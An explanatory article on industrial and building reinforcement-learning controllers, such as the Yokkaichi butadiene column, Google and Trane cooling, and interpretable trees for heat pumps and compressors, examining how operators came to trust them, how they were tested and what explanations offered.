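The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, because the alternative, steam, costs money. Changing the heat changes how fast liquid boils away, so an adjustment that saves steam can upset the level. Rain or snow can also cool the equipment suddenly.

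The plant had tried to automate the valves with its distributed control system (DCS), the software operators use to run the process, and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to give setpoints to PID loops. Neither worked well enough, so operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, day and night. In *スマート保安事例集*, a collection by Japan's economy ministry (METI) of industrial safety projects it subsidised, Yokogawa and JSR expected automation to save about 70 person-days a year. With eight-hour days, that is roughly one minute per adjustment, so the burden was probably the constant interruption more than the hours.

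### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm is called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), and each part of the name describes one of its features. Dynamic policy programming improves a policy in restrained steps. It favours actions with a higher estimated return, but it subtracts a penalty for departing from the previous policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In simplified form, the update is

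$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from that action, and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a policy opens a valve 20% of the time and otherwise leaves it alone, and after the latest trials the estimated return from opening it is one unit higher than from leaving it alone. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of opening rises to 29%. With $\eta = 5$, it rises to 97%, which would be a serious mistake if the estimate was high only by chance. Small steps matter most when there are few trials to learn from. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that keeps improving even when its settings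 are poorly chosen.

The kernel measures how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate returns in a new state from similar states it has already visited, so experience with the column 49% full also informs its estimates when the column is 50% full.

"Factorial" means that the policy is split into parts, so that each valve or small group of valves has its own rule. Ten valves with five moves each have almost 10 million combinations, but only 50 separate moves. The method was built for problems of that size. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) deals with a simulated chemical plant with a huge number of units. Two valves with five moves each have only 25 combinations, so the butadiene column hardly needs this feature.

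Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of the inventors of FKDPP, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it needs only about 30 learning trials because Yokogawa builds its knowledge of plant control into it. His co-developer Takamitsu Matsubara says much of that knowledge is in the reward function. The companies' accounts do not include the reward function for this column, so outsiders cannot see how it weighs steam use against keeping the level steady.

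Once trained, the policy needs little computation, as *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes of reinforcement learning in general. Model-predictive control has to solve an optimization problem while it runs, but that calculation also produces a forecast of the process, which a designer can show on the operator's screen. This kind of policy produces only the next move, so an operator who wants to know where the level will be in an hour needs a separate model.

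### Engineers review the controller

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulated column, and FKDPP learned on it by trial and error. The engineers then checked the controller against records of past operation and live data. The test summary that Yokogawa (2022) published with JSR lists their questions, including whether control was stable, what the controller did when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

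Past records can show what the controller would have done in an old disturbance, but not how the column would have responded, because the operators acted differently at the time. The engineers therefore had to judge many of the controller's moves by whether they made sense. According to Control Global, the team went back to training the controller if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

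Here "explain" seems to have meant that engineers could account for the behaviour using their own knowledge of the process. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the controller produced feature attributions, a surrogate model or any other explanation of itself. Yokogawa listed "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits in 2022 without saying what that meant.

A government document from the middle of the project supports this reading. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) sets out requirements for seven industrial AI systems. One, which predicts pipe corrosion, is required to show which variables led to a warning. The requirements for the butadiene column cover safe output limits, stable output and energy efficiency, but not giving reasons for the recommended values, even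 though the operator at that stage was supposed to judge from experience whether each value was appropriate.

The engineers' test had a clear advantage over a more agreeable display because it led them to change the controller itself. But engineers using the test may reject a good strategy because nobody has thought of it before, or accept a bad one because it resembles what they would have done. The companies do not report how often they sent the model back or for what behaviour, so readers cannot tell how much this step improved the model.

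### Operators enter the moves by hand

The controller ran in advisory mode for about six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the valve setting into the DCS if they accepted it. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at the conference that the long review reduced the risk and "helped operators understand and trust the model."

The arrangement let operators watch their own column respond to the controller's choices, which no simulator or attribution chart could have shown them. At one every 15 minutes, the controller would have made about 17,500 recommendations in six months. The companies have not reported what share of them operators rejected. That share would directly measure reliance, and a fall in it would be evidence of growing trust.

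Advisory mode also leaves some recommendations untested, because operators presumably rejected the ones that looked most dangerous or strange. The six good months therefore reflect the controller and the operators together. In closed loop, operators no longer screen the recommendations, so the kinds they rejected will reach the valves for the first time.

### Closed loop, with an off switch

The team made that change in January 2022, as Google had done with its data-centre cooling. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rules limited what the controller could do, the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation.

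From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Some operators were still nervous, even after six months of advice. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalled that operators phoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. Some surprising behaviour had evidently passed the engineers' review.

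The calls also make the headline result harder to interpret. Operators who call a colleague before using the off switch may not feel free to use it on their own judgement, and a run without a takeover may partly be due to what the colleague told them. An explanation of the strange moves might have helped at this point, either by reassuring the operators or by giving them better grounds for stopping the controller. The same team member said that operators now feel comfortable letting the controller operate the valves.

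### What the results are measured against

The controller went back into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By then it had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. Plant staff said it worked within ±5% of the target level and they hoped to narrow this to ±2%. They did not give the range that operators had achieved by hand. According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

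The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. A footnote in the joint announcement by Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2023) gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% does not apply to the whole plant's steam use. The companies give no tonnages and do not say whether they adjusted for weather or feed composition, both of which affect the column.

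The accounts also disagree about which controller produced this record. In the 2023 announcement, the companies said the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, which they considered a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's later customer story describes a new, more stable version, modified using ENEOS Materials' data, that started in April 2022. If the later account is right, one version controlled the column during the 35-day run and another for most of the four years. Staff were also working on another model, confident that they could return to the current one if the new one failed.

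### The case for trusting the record

The column is good evidence that operators can learn to trust a controller by watching it work behind independent safety layers, without an explanation of each action. Explaining each action might even defeat the purpose, because an operator who read a justification for every valve movement would again be interrupted every 15 minutes, or more often.

A track record also reflects things that an explanation leaves out, such as a faulty sensor. Steam use, product quality and the level in the column depend on everything, including the sensors, the valves and errors in the simulator, so a record of them is a good basis for calibrated trust.

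Safety layers have the advantage of working even when nobody understands the controller. If operators at Yokkaichi misread what it was doing, the interlocks would still act. Kanokogi compared the operators' remaining job to monitoring PID or advanced process control, which they do without asking why each correction occurred. ENEOS Materials has also kept the controller for four years in a process it depends on, which is stronger evidence than a favourable quotation.

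The argument is strongest for a problem like this one, where the controller controls two valves, its results show up in ordinary measurements, and operators can go back to the old method. It would be weaker where mistakes take months to appear or operators have no old method to return to.

### What the record leaves open

The companies had no second column where operators got explanations or skipped the six months of advice, so they cannot separate the effect of the advisory period from that of the off switch or of habit. Engineers also required behaviour they could explain before operators relied on the system. The case therefore supports giving explanations earlier, and to engineers instead of operators, more than it supports dropping them.

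The companies report no measurement of trust either. The evidence for it is a few remarks by staff, one of whom put the controller's reliability at 100%. Taken literally, that would be overtrust, since no controller is completely reliable. Companies also rarely give conference talks about controllers they have switched off, so the public record overrepresents successes.

Even a flawless record can't rule out rare problems. If problems occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in a period $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which is less than 5% when $\lambda$ is above about $3/T$. At that level, the 35-day run rules out only problems more frequent than one every 12 days. Four clean years rule out only those more frequent than one every 16 months, provided the controller didn't change. A disturbance that occurs once a decade on average has a two in three chance of not occurring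 in four years.

Interlocks and alarms protect against some of these rare events, but they respond to dangerous readings and would not detect a controller that wasted steam within safe limits, so Yokogawa and JSR built separate software to monitor the state of the process and measure the controller's benefit. Switching the controller off also has a weakness, because someone must then go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and after four years newer operators may never have done it. Kansai Electric, a power company in the same METI collection, worried that dependence on "black box" technology would erode such skills, and added notes on the finer points of the work to its manuals. ENEOS Materials' staff said they could learn new techniques by watching the controller, but operators who see a move without knowing the reason for it cannot tell when it would be wrong to copy.

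The Liaison Council's document also describes a controller for automatic plant operation that ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks were developing. Its requirements included a signal that the plant had moved outside the conditions the AI was trained on. The requirements listed for the butadiene column do not include one. Such a signal would not explain any valve movement, but it could warn operators that past performance was no longer a good guide, possibly well before a reading reached an alarm limit.

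## Cooling plants in data centres and commercial buildings

Google moved from advice to direct control more than three years before the distillation column did, largely because following the advice was too much work. In 2016 Google and DeepMind gave data-centre operators a model that recommended cooling settings. Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without it.

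The operators had still learned from the advice. For example, they began to spread the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer. They learned this from seeing many recommendations, not from an explanation of any single one. Operators can apply a lesson like that without the model, and can recognise it when a controller does the same thing.

By August 2018 the software controlled cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, discarded those with low-confidence predictions, and picked the best of the rest. Operators wrote the list of safety limits that the software applied to its own choices, and the local control system checked the result against a second list. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time. Gamble and Gao do not publish the limits, but they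 say that Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrow operating range and gave up some savings by doing so. The average saving was about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. The 40% from 2016 was a maximum, so comparing it with the 30% average does not show that direct control saved less.

During a tornado watch in the Midwest, the controller changed a plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive, but closer scrutiny showed that the change made sense for saving energy under the circumstances. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports this but doesn't say who examined the change or how long they took. With a storm approaching, an operator who needs an hour to establish that a strange setting is harmless may reasonably switch the controller off first. All the published cases in which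 the controller surprised operators turned out well, probably because Google chose which cases to publish.

### How the Trane controller chose its setpoints

There is much more detail on the two sites where Luo and colleagues tested a descendant of this system with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One was a university chiller plant, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

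Every five minutes the controller generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of their training data, each predicted what every candidate would do to the plant's energy use and to 24 readings that had to stay within limits. The average of the ten predictions served as the forecast, and their standard deviation as a measure of doubt. A candidate $a$ stayed in the running only if, for every limit $u$,

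$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the forecast of the limited reading, $\sigma_c$ is the doubt about it, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Among the survivors the controller normally picked the one with the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$, the energy forecast plus the doubt about that. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.2 °C, and three invented candidates remain:

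| Candidate | Power forecast (kW) | Warmest water forecast (°C) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 7.0 ± 0.1 | Chosen, with a score of 410 |
| B | 380 ± 50 | 6.9 ± 0.1 | Allowed, with a score of 430 |
| C | 370 ± 10 | 7.1 ± 0.3 | Rejected, because 7.4 is above the limit |

The controller chooses A although A has the highest power forecast. But in 5% of its decisions the controller explored, counting uncertainty about a candidate in that candidate's favour in order to learn more. It would then prefer B to A. Telling an operator that "this setting uses the least energy" would be false in that case, because the controller would be trying B as an experiment.

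This design makes one kind of counterfactual explanation easy to produce. If a manager asks why the controller did not choose C, the calculation already contains the answer. That explanation would be faithful to the controller, but only as accurate as the temperature forecast. Luo and colleagues describe engineers tracing the filtering steps to debug the system, but they do not mention showing the results to facility managers.

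### An objective that managers can check

The energy forecast was the average power over the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues did not test whether facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than a discount factor, but they plausibly might. With five-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on future energy use halves in just under six hours; with 0.98, it halves in just under three. A manager has no obvious basis for choosing between these factors. No meter displays a discounted sum either, whereas anyone can check a forecast 15-minute average against the power meter once the 15 minutes have passed.

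A fixed horizon also makes clear what the controller cannot predict. The chillers were allowed to switch on and off at most once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller would have had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The team used hand-written rules for this decision instead. They also excluded the chillers' starting order from the experiment, because that order has to balance wear over several weeks.

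Luo and colleagues also kept limits in degrees and flow rates, which managers already use. A common approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reading goes out of range, but then somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of overheating is worth. The team found it very hard to get such numbers from people.

Agreeing on the limits took a long time. There were 59 limits on settings, which the controller could always obey, and 24 on readings, which it could obey only if its forecasts were right. Facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits also depended on others. One temperature limit was calculated using nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, and few people could check the formula by reading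 it.

### What looked wrong, and what the team changed

Most of the corrections came from people comparing the controller's behaviour with what they expected of a cooling plant.

| What the team noticed | What they found | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| At some steps the controller produced no settings | The limits conflicted, so no candidate survived | They resolved the conflicts with Trane |
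| The hand-written rules did things that the controller would have done but could not | Some limits were too strict | They relaxed those limits |
| Both the controller and the hand-written rules broke certain limits | The limits were too tight | They revised them with Trane |
| Forecasts hardly reacted to changes in the settings | The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so the model relied on other inputs | They cut the inputs using expert knowledge and split the network into parts |
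| The model still misjudged the condenser water pumps | In the old data, pump use probably moved together with other settings | They trained only on data from the learned controller, discarding about ten times as much |
| Readings were missing, stuck, jumping or physically impossible, or used different units from the limits | Sensors and records were faulty | They repaired or dropped the data and wrote a checklist for the second site |
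| The controller performed oddly or the plant rejected it | Automatic checks had missed faults in the live data | They built debugging tools and fixed the faults with Trane and the facility manager |

The objective stayed the same throughout. Every correction concerned the limits, the data or the model.

The model that did not account for the control settings still forecast energy use well, because energy use depends heavily on weather and load, but it was useless for choosing those settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and watching the forecast. They then listed a few dozen relationships that the model should reproduce, each supported by both HVAC (heating, ventilation and air-conditioning) experts and plant data. For example, running two chillers takes more power than running one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), but less when it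 needs 800 tons. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model, and the team accepted worse overall forecasts to reduce this error.

These tests are "what if" explanations with the answers worked out beforehand. They would probably have caught the problem with alkali in the invented digester. They are more reliable than an engineer's impression that a chart looks sensible, because the team checked the expected answers against the plant. They cannot reveal an error in a relationship that nobody thought to test.

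Two surprising behaviours of the controller led to no correction. It often set the cooling towers to supply colder water than the hand-written rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers. It also set some chillers to 47 °F (8.3 °C) when the limit for the supply water was 45 °F (7.2 °C). The sensors inside those chillers read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit applied, so a setpoint of 47 °F produced a reading of 45 °F at the pipe.

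Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the sensor on the shared pipe is accurate. If that sensor reads too low, the building is getting warmer water than its manager agreed to. The controller cannot distinguish the two cases because the limit applies to the sensor's reading, not the water's actual temperature. An explanation that showed the two-degree offset would be useful mainly as a reason to check both sensors against a reference thermometer.

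To measure savings, the team ran the plant with the controller and the hand-written rules on alternate days for three months, excluded the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and load. The controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had already tuned the hand-written rules, so an average building might save more. Savings grew during the test, but the repairs, extra data and cooler weather all came over the same period. Luo and colleagues say they could not assess how much each repair contributed, so the benefit of the experts' corrections is plausible but unmeasured.

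### Engineers judge explanations of faults

Faulty sensors and valves are a problem in buildings with or without a learned controller. Researchers have tested explanations more directly on models that diagnose these faults. These models classify faults but do not control the equipment, so findings about them may not apply to controllers.

Meas, Machlev and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, trained a classifier to recognise faults in air-handling units, which filter, heat or cool air and blow it into a building. They used 14 months of data from an Estonian shopping mall. The classifier recognised five faults, including a leaking heating valve and a broken fan-pressure sensor, and was right almost every time in testing. The test probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers split the readings at random, so readings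 taken 15 minutes apart during the same fault could end up in both the training and test data.

Seven HVAC engineers first said what an explanation should contain. They considered it critical to show only the relevant variables, important to include a short history of the fault and an option to add variables, and optional to include feature attribution. Some also wanted to see the cost of leaving the fault alone, how often it had happened before, and a healthy reading for comparison.

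The researchers then built a display based on these wishes. It plotted the sensor readings for the hours before the fault and labelled the relevant ones with their SHAP contributions as percentages. The engineers rated this display and two standard SHAP charts from 1 to 5. For the leaking valve, the new display averaged 4.71, against 3.14 and 2.28 for the standard charts. For the pressure sensor, the averages were 3.71, 3.00 and 2.71. The new display's median rating for the pressure sensor was 5, so four engineers must have given it a 5 while the other three averaged 2.

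The ratings do not show that the attributions helped. The new display also contained the sensor readings, which the engineers could have used to diagnose the fault on their own, as many digester operators did with their forecasts. The engineers always saw the new display last, after two charts about the same type of fault. All the examples were real faults, so nobody had to notice that the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

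The engineers' objections are more informative than the scores. One engineer thought that fan pressure should count more than fan speed in diagnosing the broken pressure sensor. In the published example, speed contributed 68% and pressure 13%. But the unit calculates fan speed from the pressure reading, so a broken sensor disturbs both, and a model can detect the fault from either. The attribution may have described the model accurately but highlighted a symptom of the fault instead of its source. Another engineer doubted that the heating valve was leaking. The air might have warmed in a long duct between two badly placed sensors, and no attribution based on the existing readings could show whether the valve was leaking.

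### What facility managers want from learned advice

Facility managers may need something different from engineers, because they have to decide what to do about a fault. For *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?* (2021), Degen, Budnik and colleagues interviewed four facility managers about a building management system that reports incidents, such as a failing air conditioner, along with likely causes. The managers expected different things from the system if it used machine learning instead of fixed rules. They wanted several possible answers for each incident, a confidence level for each, and supporting detail in the language of building technology.

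Managers can more naturally compare the model's output with their own experience when it gives several answers, whereas they tend to accept or reject a single answer. Degen and colleagues expect trust to grow when a manager confirms a high-confidence answer, and propose that managers correct the model when such an answer is wrong. This would help calibrate trust if managers do check the answers and the confidence levels are accurate, so that about nine in ten answers marked 90% are right. One engineer in the Estonian study said that a fault probability of 1.00 is more convincing than 0.97, but relying on that difference would lead to mistakes if the model were overconfident.

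Four people's wishes are a small basis for a design, and none of the four had to work with the result. A controller like Trane's could offer something similar by listing its best few candidates with its uncertainty about each. But nobody can check the second-best setpoint the way a technician can check an air conditioner. A new list would also arrive every five minutes, and reviewing it is the kind of work Google's operators asked to stop doing.

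### Field trials up to 2026

Since the Trane experiments, learned control has spread slowly. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 104 papers with tests in real buildings, about 4% of the literature. They judged that 71% of the tests used methods that might estimate performance unreliably. In the rest, commercial buildings saved 13% on average, the same as the better of Trane's two sites. Only 13 papers reported the cost of installing and running the system, or discussed the difficulties.

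Opaque controllers have not clearly outperformed ones with a readable structure. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that in a month-long test in a house, reinforcement learning saved about 20.9% and model-predictive control about 18.1%. The paper also recommends deleting data from an adaptive controller's training whenever the equipment did not carry out the controller's choice. Otherwise, every operator override would train the controller to associate its own choice with the result of the operator's.

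At an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predictive control cut the energy use of the rooftop cooling units by about 40% over 31 mild days. The laboratory's facilities engineers then wrote simple schedules that adjusted the air temperature according to the weather outside. These imitated the controller and kept much of the saving with far less complexity, according to *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024). The schedules are in effect a readable surrogate model that runs the building itself, which removes the usual concern that a surrogate may misdescribe the controller in use.

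In two Austrian projects, moving from simulation to real buildings was harder than expected. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that early reinforcement-learning experiments looked promising in simulation, but that the gap between simulation and a real university building was larger than they had anticipated.

One of the newest systems, for hotels, chooses positions for chilled-water valves on 104 units, but it has run only in shadow mode, so it logs its choices and nobody carries them out. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults from its development. An early simulator, built from the hotel's records, had learned that hot rooms and open valves go together, but not that opening the valve cools the room. The second fault was a reward for using less energy than a target, which favoured closing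 the valve and letting the room overheat. The developers set that reward to zero, a change to the objective that the Trane team never had to make. A manager could have predicted the second fault from a plain description of the reward, without any explanation of the network.

### Do operators switch off controllers they cannot read?

Papers on building control often describe operators' distrust or lack of understanding as an obstacle to using automated controllers. Zech and colleagues write that an operator who does not trust a system will disable it, but they say they claim no formal empirical method. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), which reviews language models as a possible remedy, lists operators' inability to interpret or override black-box controllers as a barrier to adoption. The claim about overriding does not fit the best-documented systems.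 Google's operators could leave AI control at any time, and at Trane's sites the controller could not start until someone flipped a switch.

Testimony from practitioners is stronger evidence, though still not a measurement. Participants at a 2023 workshop organised by Henze and colleagues said that a single frustrated operator can end a project. The reasons they gave were mostly unrelated to opacity, such as occupant complaints, failed connections, and earlier vendors who promised to "optimise" the building and did not deliver. Explaining the controller's choices would not address these problems.

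Interviews with operators might settle the question, but the largest set here was about operators' relations with occupants. For *Communication Breakdown*, Ruiz, Day and colleagues interviewed 72 building operators in seven countries. The overrides the paper discusses are made by occupants, for example by blocking vents or tricking a thermostat.

*Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at a Californian office building closed the outside-air dampers by hand to keep out wildfire smoke in 2024, while a predictive controller was running the cooling. The researchers then added a "smoke mode" so that the controller would stop relying on outside air. The staff intervened because the controller had no information about the smoke, not because it was hard to understand. A way to give it that information was therefore more useful to them than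 an explanation of its decisions.

Luo and colleagues come closest to the case people usually have in mind. Both their team and Trane could switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and it also shut down automatically when it broke a limit by too much. They do not report how often or why anyone switched it off, just as the companies at the butadiene column did not report how many recommendations operators rejected. Trane had to switch the controller back on by hand each time and could easily have recorded the reason for the shutdown then.

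## Heat pumps and compressors: reading a learned controller for errors

The team that built the Trane controller found most of its faults by watching it run. Researchers working on heat pumps, batteries and compressors have instead examined the controller itself, hoping to catch faults before any equipment runs. Some replace the neural network with a readable decision tree. Others keep the network and compute how much each input contributes to its output, or build the controller around quantities with a physical meaning, such as how quickly a house loses heat.

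### Turning a neural network into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the room is colder than 21 °C, and each series ends in a leaf that holds an action. The usual way to train a neural network, by many small corrections, works badly on such a tree. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, and then suddenly changes the answer. A differentiable tree avoids this by making each question soft. In the version that Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, a node sends a state $x$ down its left branch with probability

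$$p_L(x) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(w \cdot x + b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per input, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the probability moves from 0 to 1.

The tree learns to imitate a neural network, called the teacher, that had already learned to run a heat pump in a simulated house. (A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outside air indoors.) The teacher's inputs are the hour, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest comfortable temperature, and it selects one of five power levels. Each leaf of the tree holds a probability for each level. Training adjusts the tree's weights and leaf probabilities to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tree's probabilities and the teacher's.

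After training, the developers harden the tree by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node and replacing the probability with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a node leads to strong heating with probability $\sigma(1 - 2m - 0.1T)$, where $m$ is how far the room is above its comfort limit and $T$ is the outdoor temperature, both in °C. With the room 0.3 °C above the limit, the probability is 71% when it is −5 °C outside and 35% when it is 10 °C. Hardening drops the outdoor temperature and leaves the rule "heat strongly if the room is less than 0.5 °C above its limit", which gives strong heating in both cases. The hardened tree is readable, but it is a different controller from the trained one. Van Puyvelde and colleagues do not report separate scores for the trained and hardened trees.

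Earlier methods trained every node of a full tree at once. A full tree with five levels of questions has 31 nodes, even if fewer would do, and any change near the top sends different states to the nodes below, which makes training unstable. Van Puyvelde and colleagues add one node at a time. They train the top node, freeze it, then split the leaf that differs most from the teacher, so easy situations need only one or two questions.

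The researchers trained trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes on two months of simulated data and tested them on 14 days. With enough nodes, the trees grown this way came closer to the teacher's daily reward than full trees of the same size. The results appear only as box plots, so readers can't tell how many euros or degrees a household would give up by using the tree. The researchers measured readability by the number of nodes, and no operator or resident tried to read a tree.

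### What a readable rule gives up

A tree can resemble its teacher closely and still control badly, because the divergence counts disagreements about actions without weighting them by their effect on performance. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for controlling a battery in an office building with solar panels. On a scale where the existing control scores 0, the best learned policy scored 568 and a tree copied from it scored 29. The policy could choose any current up to 60 amperes in either direction, while the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing, which probably explains part of the gap.

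A tree fitted to records of the existing control scored −1,420, far worse than the existing control itself, so the tree was not a reliable guide to how that control worked.

Trees seem to lose less when developers train them on the task itself, without a teacher. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, Ruddick (2026) writes each tree as a list of numbers that gives the input and threshold for every question and the action at every leaf. A search program runs thousands of these lists through a simulator, keeps the best and varies them. It then prunes the branches that the best tree never used.

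Ruddick tested the method on the simulated heat pump house that Van Puyvelde and colleagues used. Across six combinations of season and electricity tariff, the trees cost an average of €0.03 per square metre more than the cheapest controller in each case, compared with €0.04 for model-predictive control with perfect forecasts and €0.27 for reinforcement learning. The trees also kept the house more comfortable than either. The best tree amounted to holding the room at about 21.2 °C, just above the comfort limit of 21 °C, and a neural network has little to add to a task that such a simple rule can solve. The reinforcement learning figures came from an earlier study, and better training might narrow the gap.

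Complex models have more room to outperform simple ones on harder tasks. In a 2022 competition to coordinate home batteries, Ruddick's tree came seventh, while a team that used a similar search to train neural networks came second. In *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?*, Ruddick, Coosemans and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 homes with heat pumps, electric water heaters and car chargers. The trees saved households an average of €82.5 a year, about €34 less than the €116.6 saved by predictive control, although the trees charged the cars more fully.

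### A readable rule that misfired

Ruddick also ran trees on real batteries and solar panels at four test houses, over 48 days between April and June 2024. In one house, the tree stored surplus solar power until midnight and then charged the battery until three in the afternoon, from the grid if necessary. It had learned this from data for January to March, when the panels produced little, so in spring the house bought power that the panels would soon have supplied.

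The fault was visible in the bills, because a controller with perfect forecasts would have cost 33% less than the tree in this house, compared with 10 to 15% less in the other three. Comparing the four trees showed why, as only this one charged the battery through the morning whatever the price. When Ruddick replaced the battery rule in simulation with one that stored surplus solar power, the gap fell to 15%.

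This is a good result for readable rules, since diagnosing the fault took one look at the tree and repairing it meant changing one rule. But the rule was just as readable before the test, and the researchers used it anyway. Someone checking the rule in March would have had to think about what it would do in May, and the tree contains nothing to suggest doing so.

The predictive controller in the same test had a fault that no description of its rules could have revealed. A gap in the measurements had put the previous day's readings in the wrong order, so the controller predicted solar power at midnight and charged a car too fast. Ruddick found this by replaying the day in a simulation and comparing the results with what had happened.

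### Testing a compressed-air controller from outside

Many factories run tools on compressed air. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control three compressors at a toolmaker's plant. Two run at variable speed and the third is either on or off. The network's inputs are the tank pressure, forecasts of air demand in five-second steps, and each compressor's current output.

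The researchers trained the learned controller in a simulator built from two weeks of measurements. On the recorded demand of one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller because it kept the average pressure lower. One simulated day is weak evidence for a saving this small. The comparison also does not show whether the plant could have saved as much by lowering the installed controller's pressure target.

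Bezold and colleagues examined the network in three ways. One was perturbation tests, in which they fixed the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the response. Output rose smoothly with demand when there was one compressor but in jumps when there were three, much as a plant starts one machine after another.

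These tests, like the Trane team's, have answers that an engineer can state in advance. More demand or less pressure should bring more air. Their weakness is the choice of states, because three of the five pressures were above the plant's limit of 8 bar and none was far below it, although low pressure stops the tools.

Gradient sensitivity measures how much the output changes when one input changes very slightly. The researchers averaged its size over 800 random states:

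$$G_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the network's output in state $s_i$ and $s_j$ is the input in question. They also computed Shapley attributions for 120 random states. Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up, usually followed by the demand forecast for the next five seconds.

In the set-up with three compressors and three forecast steps, the methods gave different rankings. Shapley values ranked the output of compressor 1 above the first forecast, while gradients ranked the first forecast above all the compressors. Both rankings can be right. If an input matters only when it crosses a threshold, its gradient is close to zero almost everywhere, but its Shapley value can still be large because it compares the present state with other states. An engineer who saw only one of the charts would not know that the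 ranking depended on the method.

Bezold and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on pressure and demand than on what each compressor is doing. The compressor inputs may also have scored low because each Shapley value measures an input's effect on the total output of all the compressors. An input that only shifts work from one compressor to another leaves that total unchanged and has a Shapley value of zero, so operators cannot use the charts to find out why a particular machine started.

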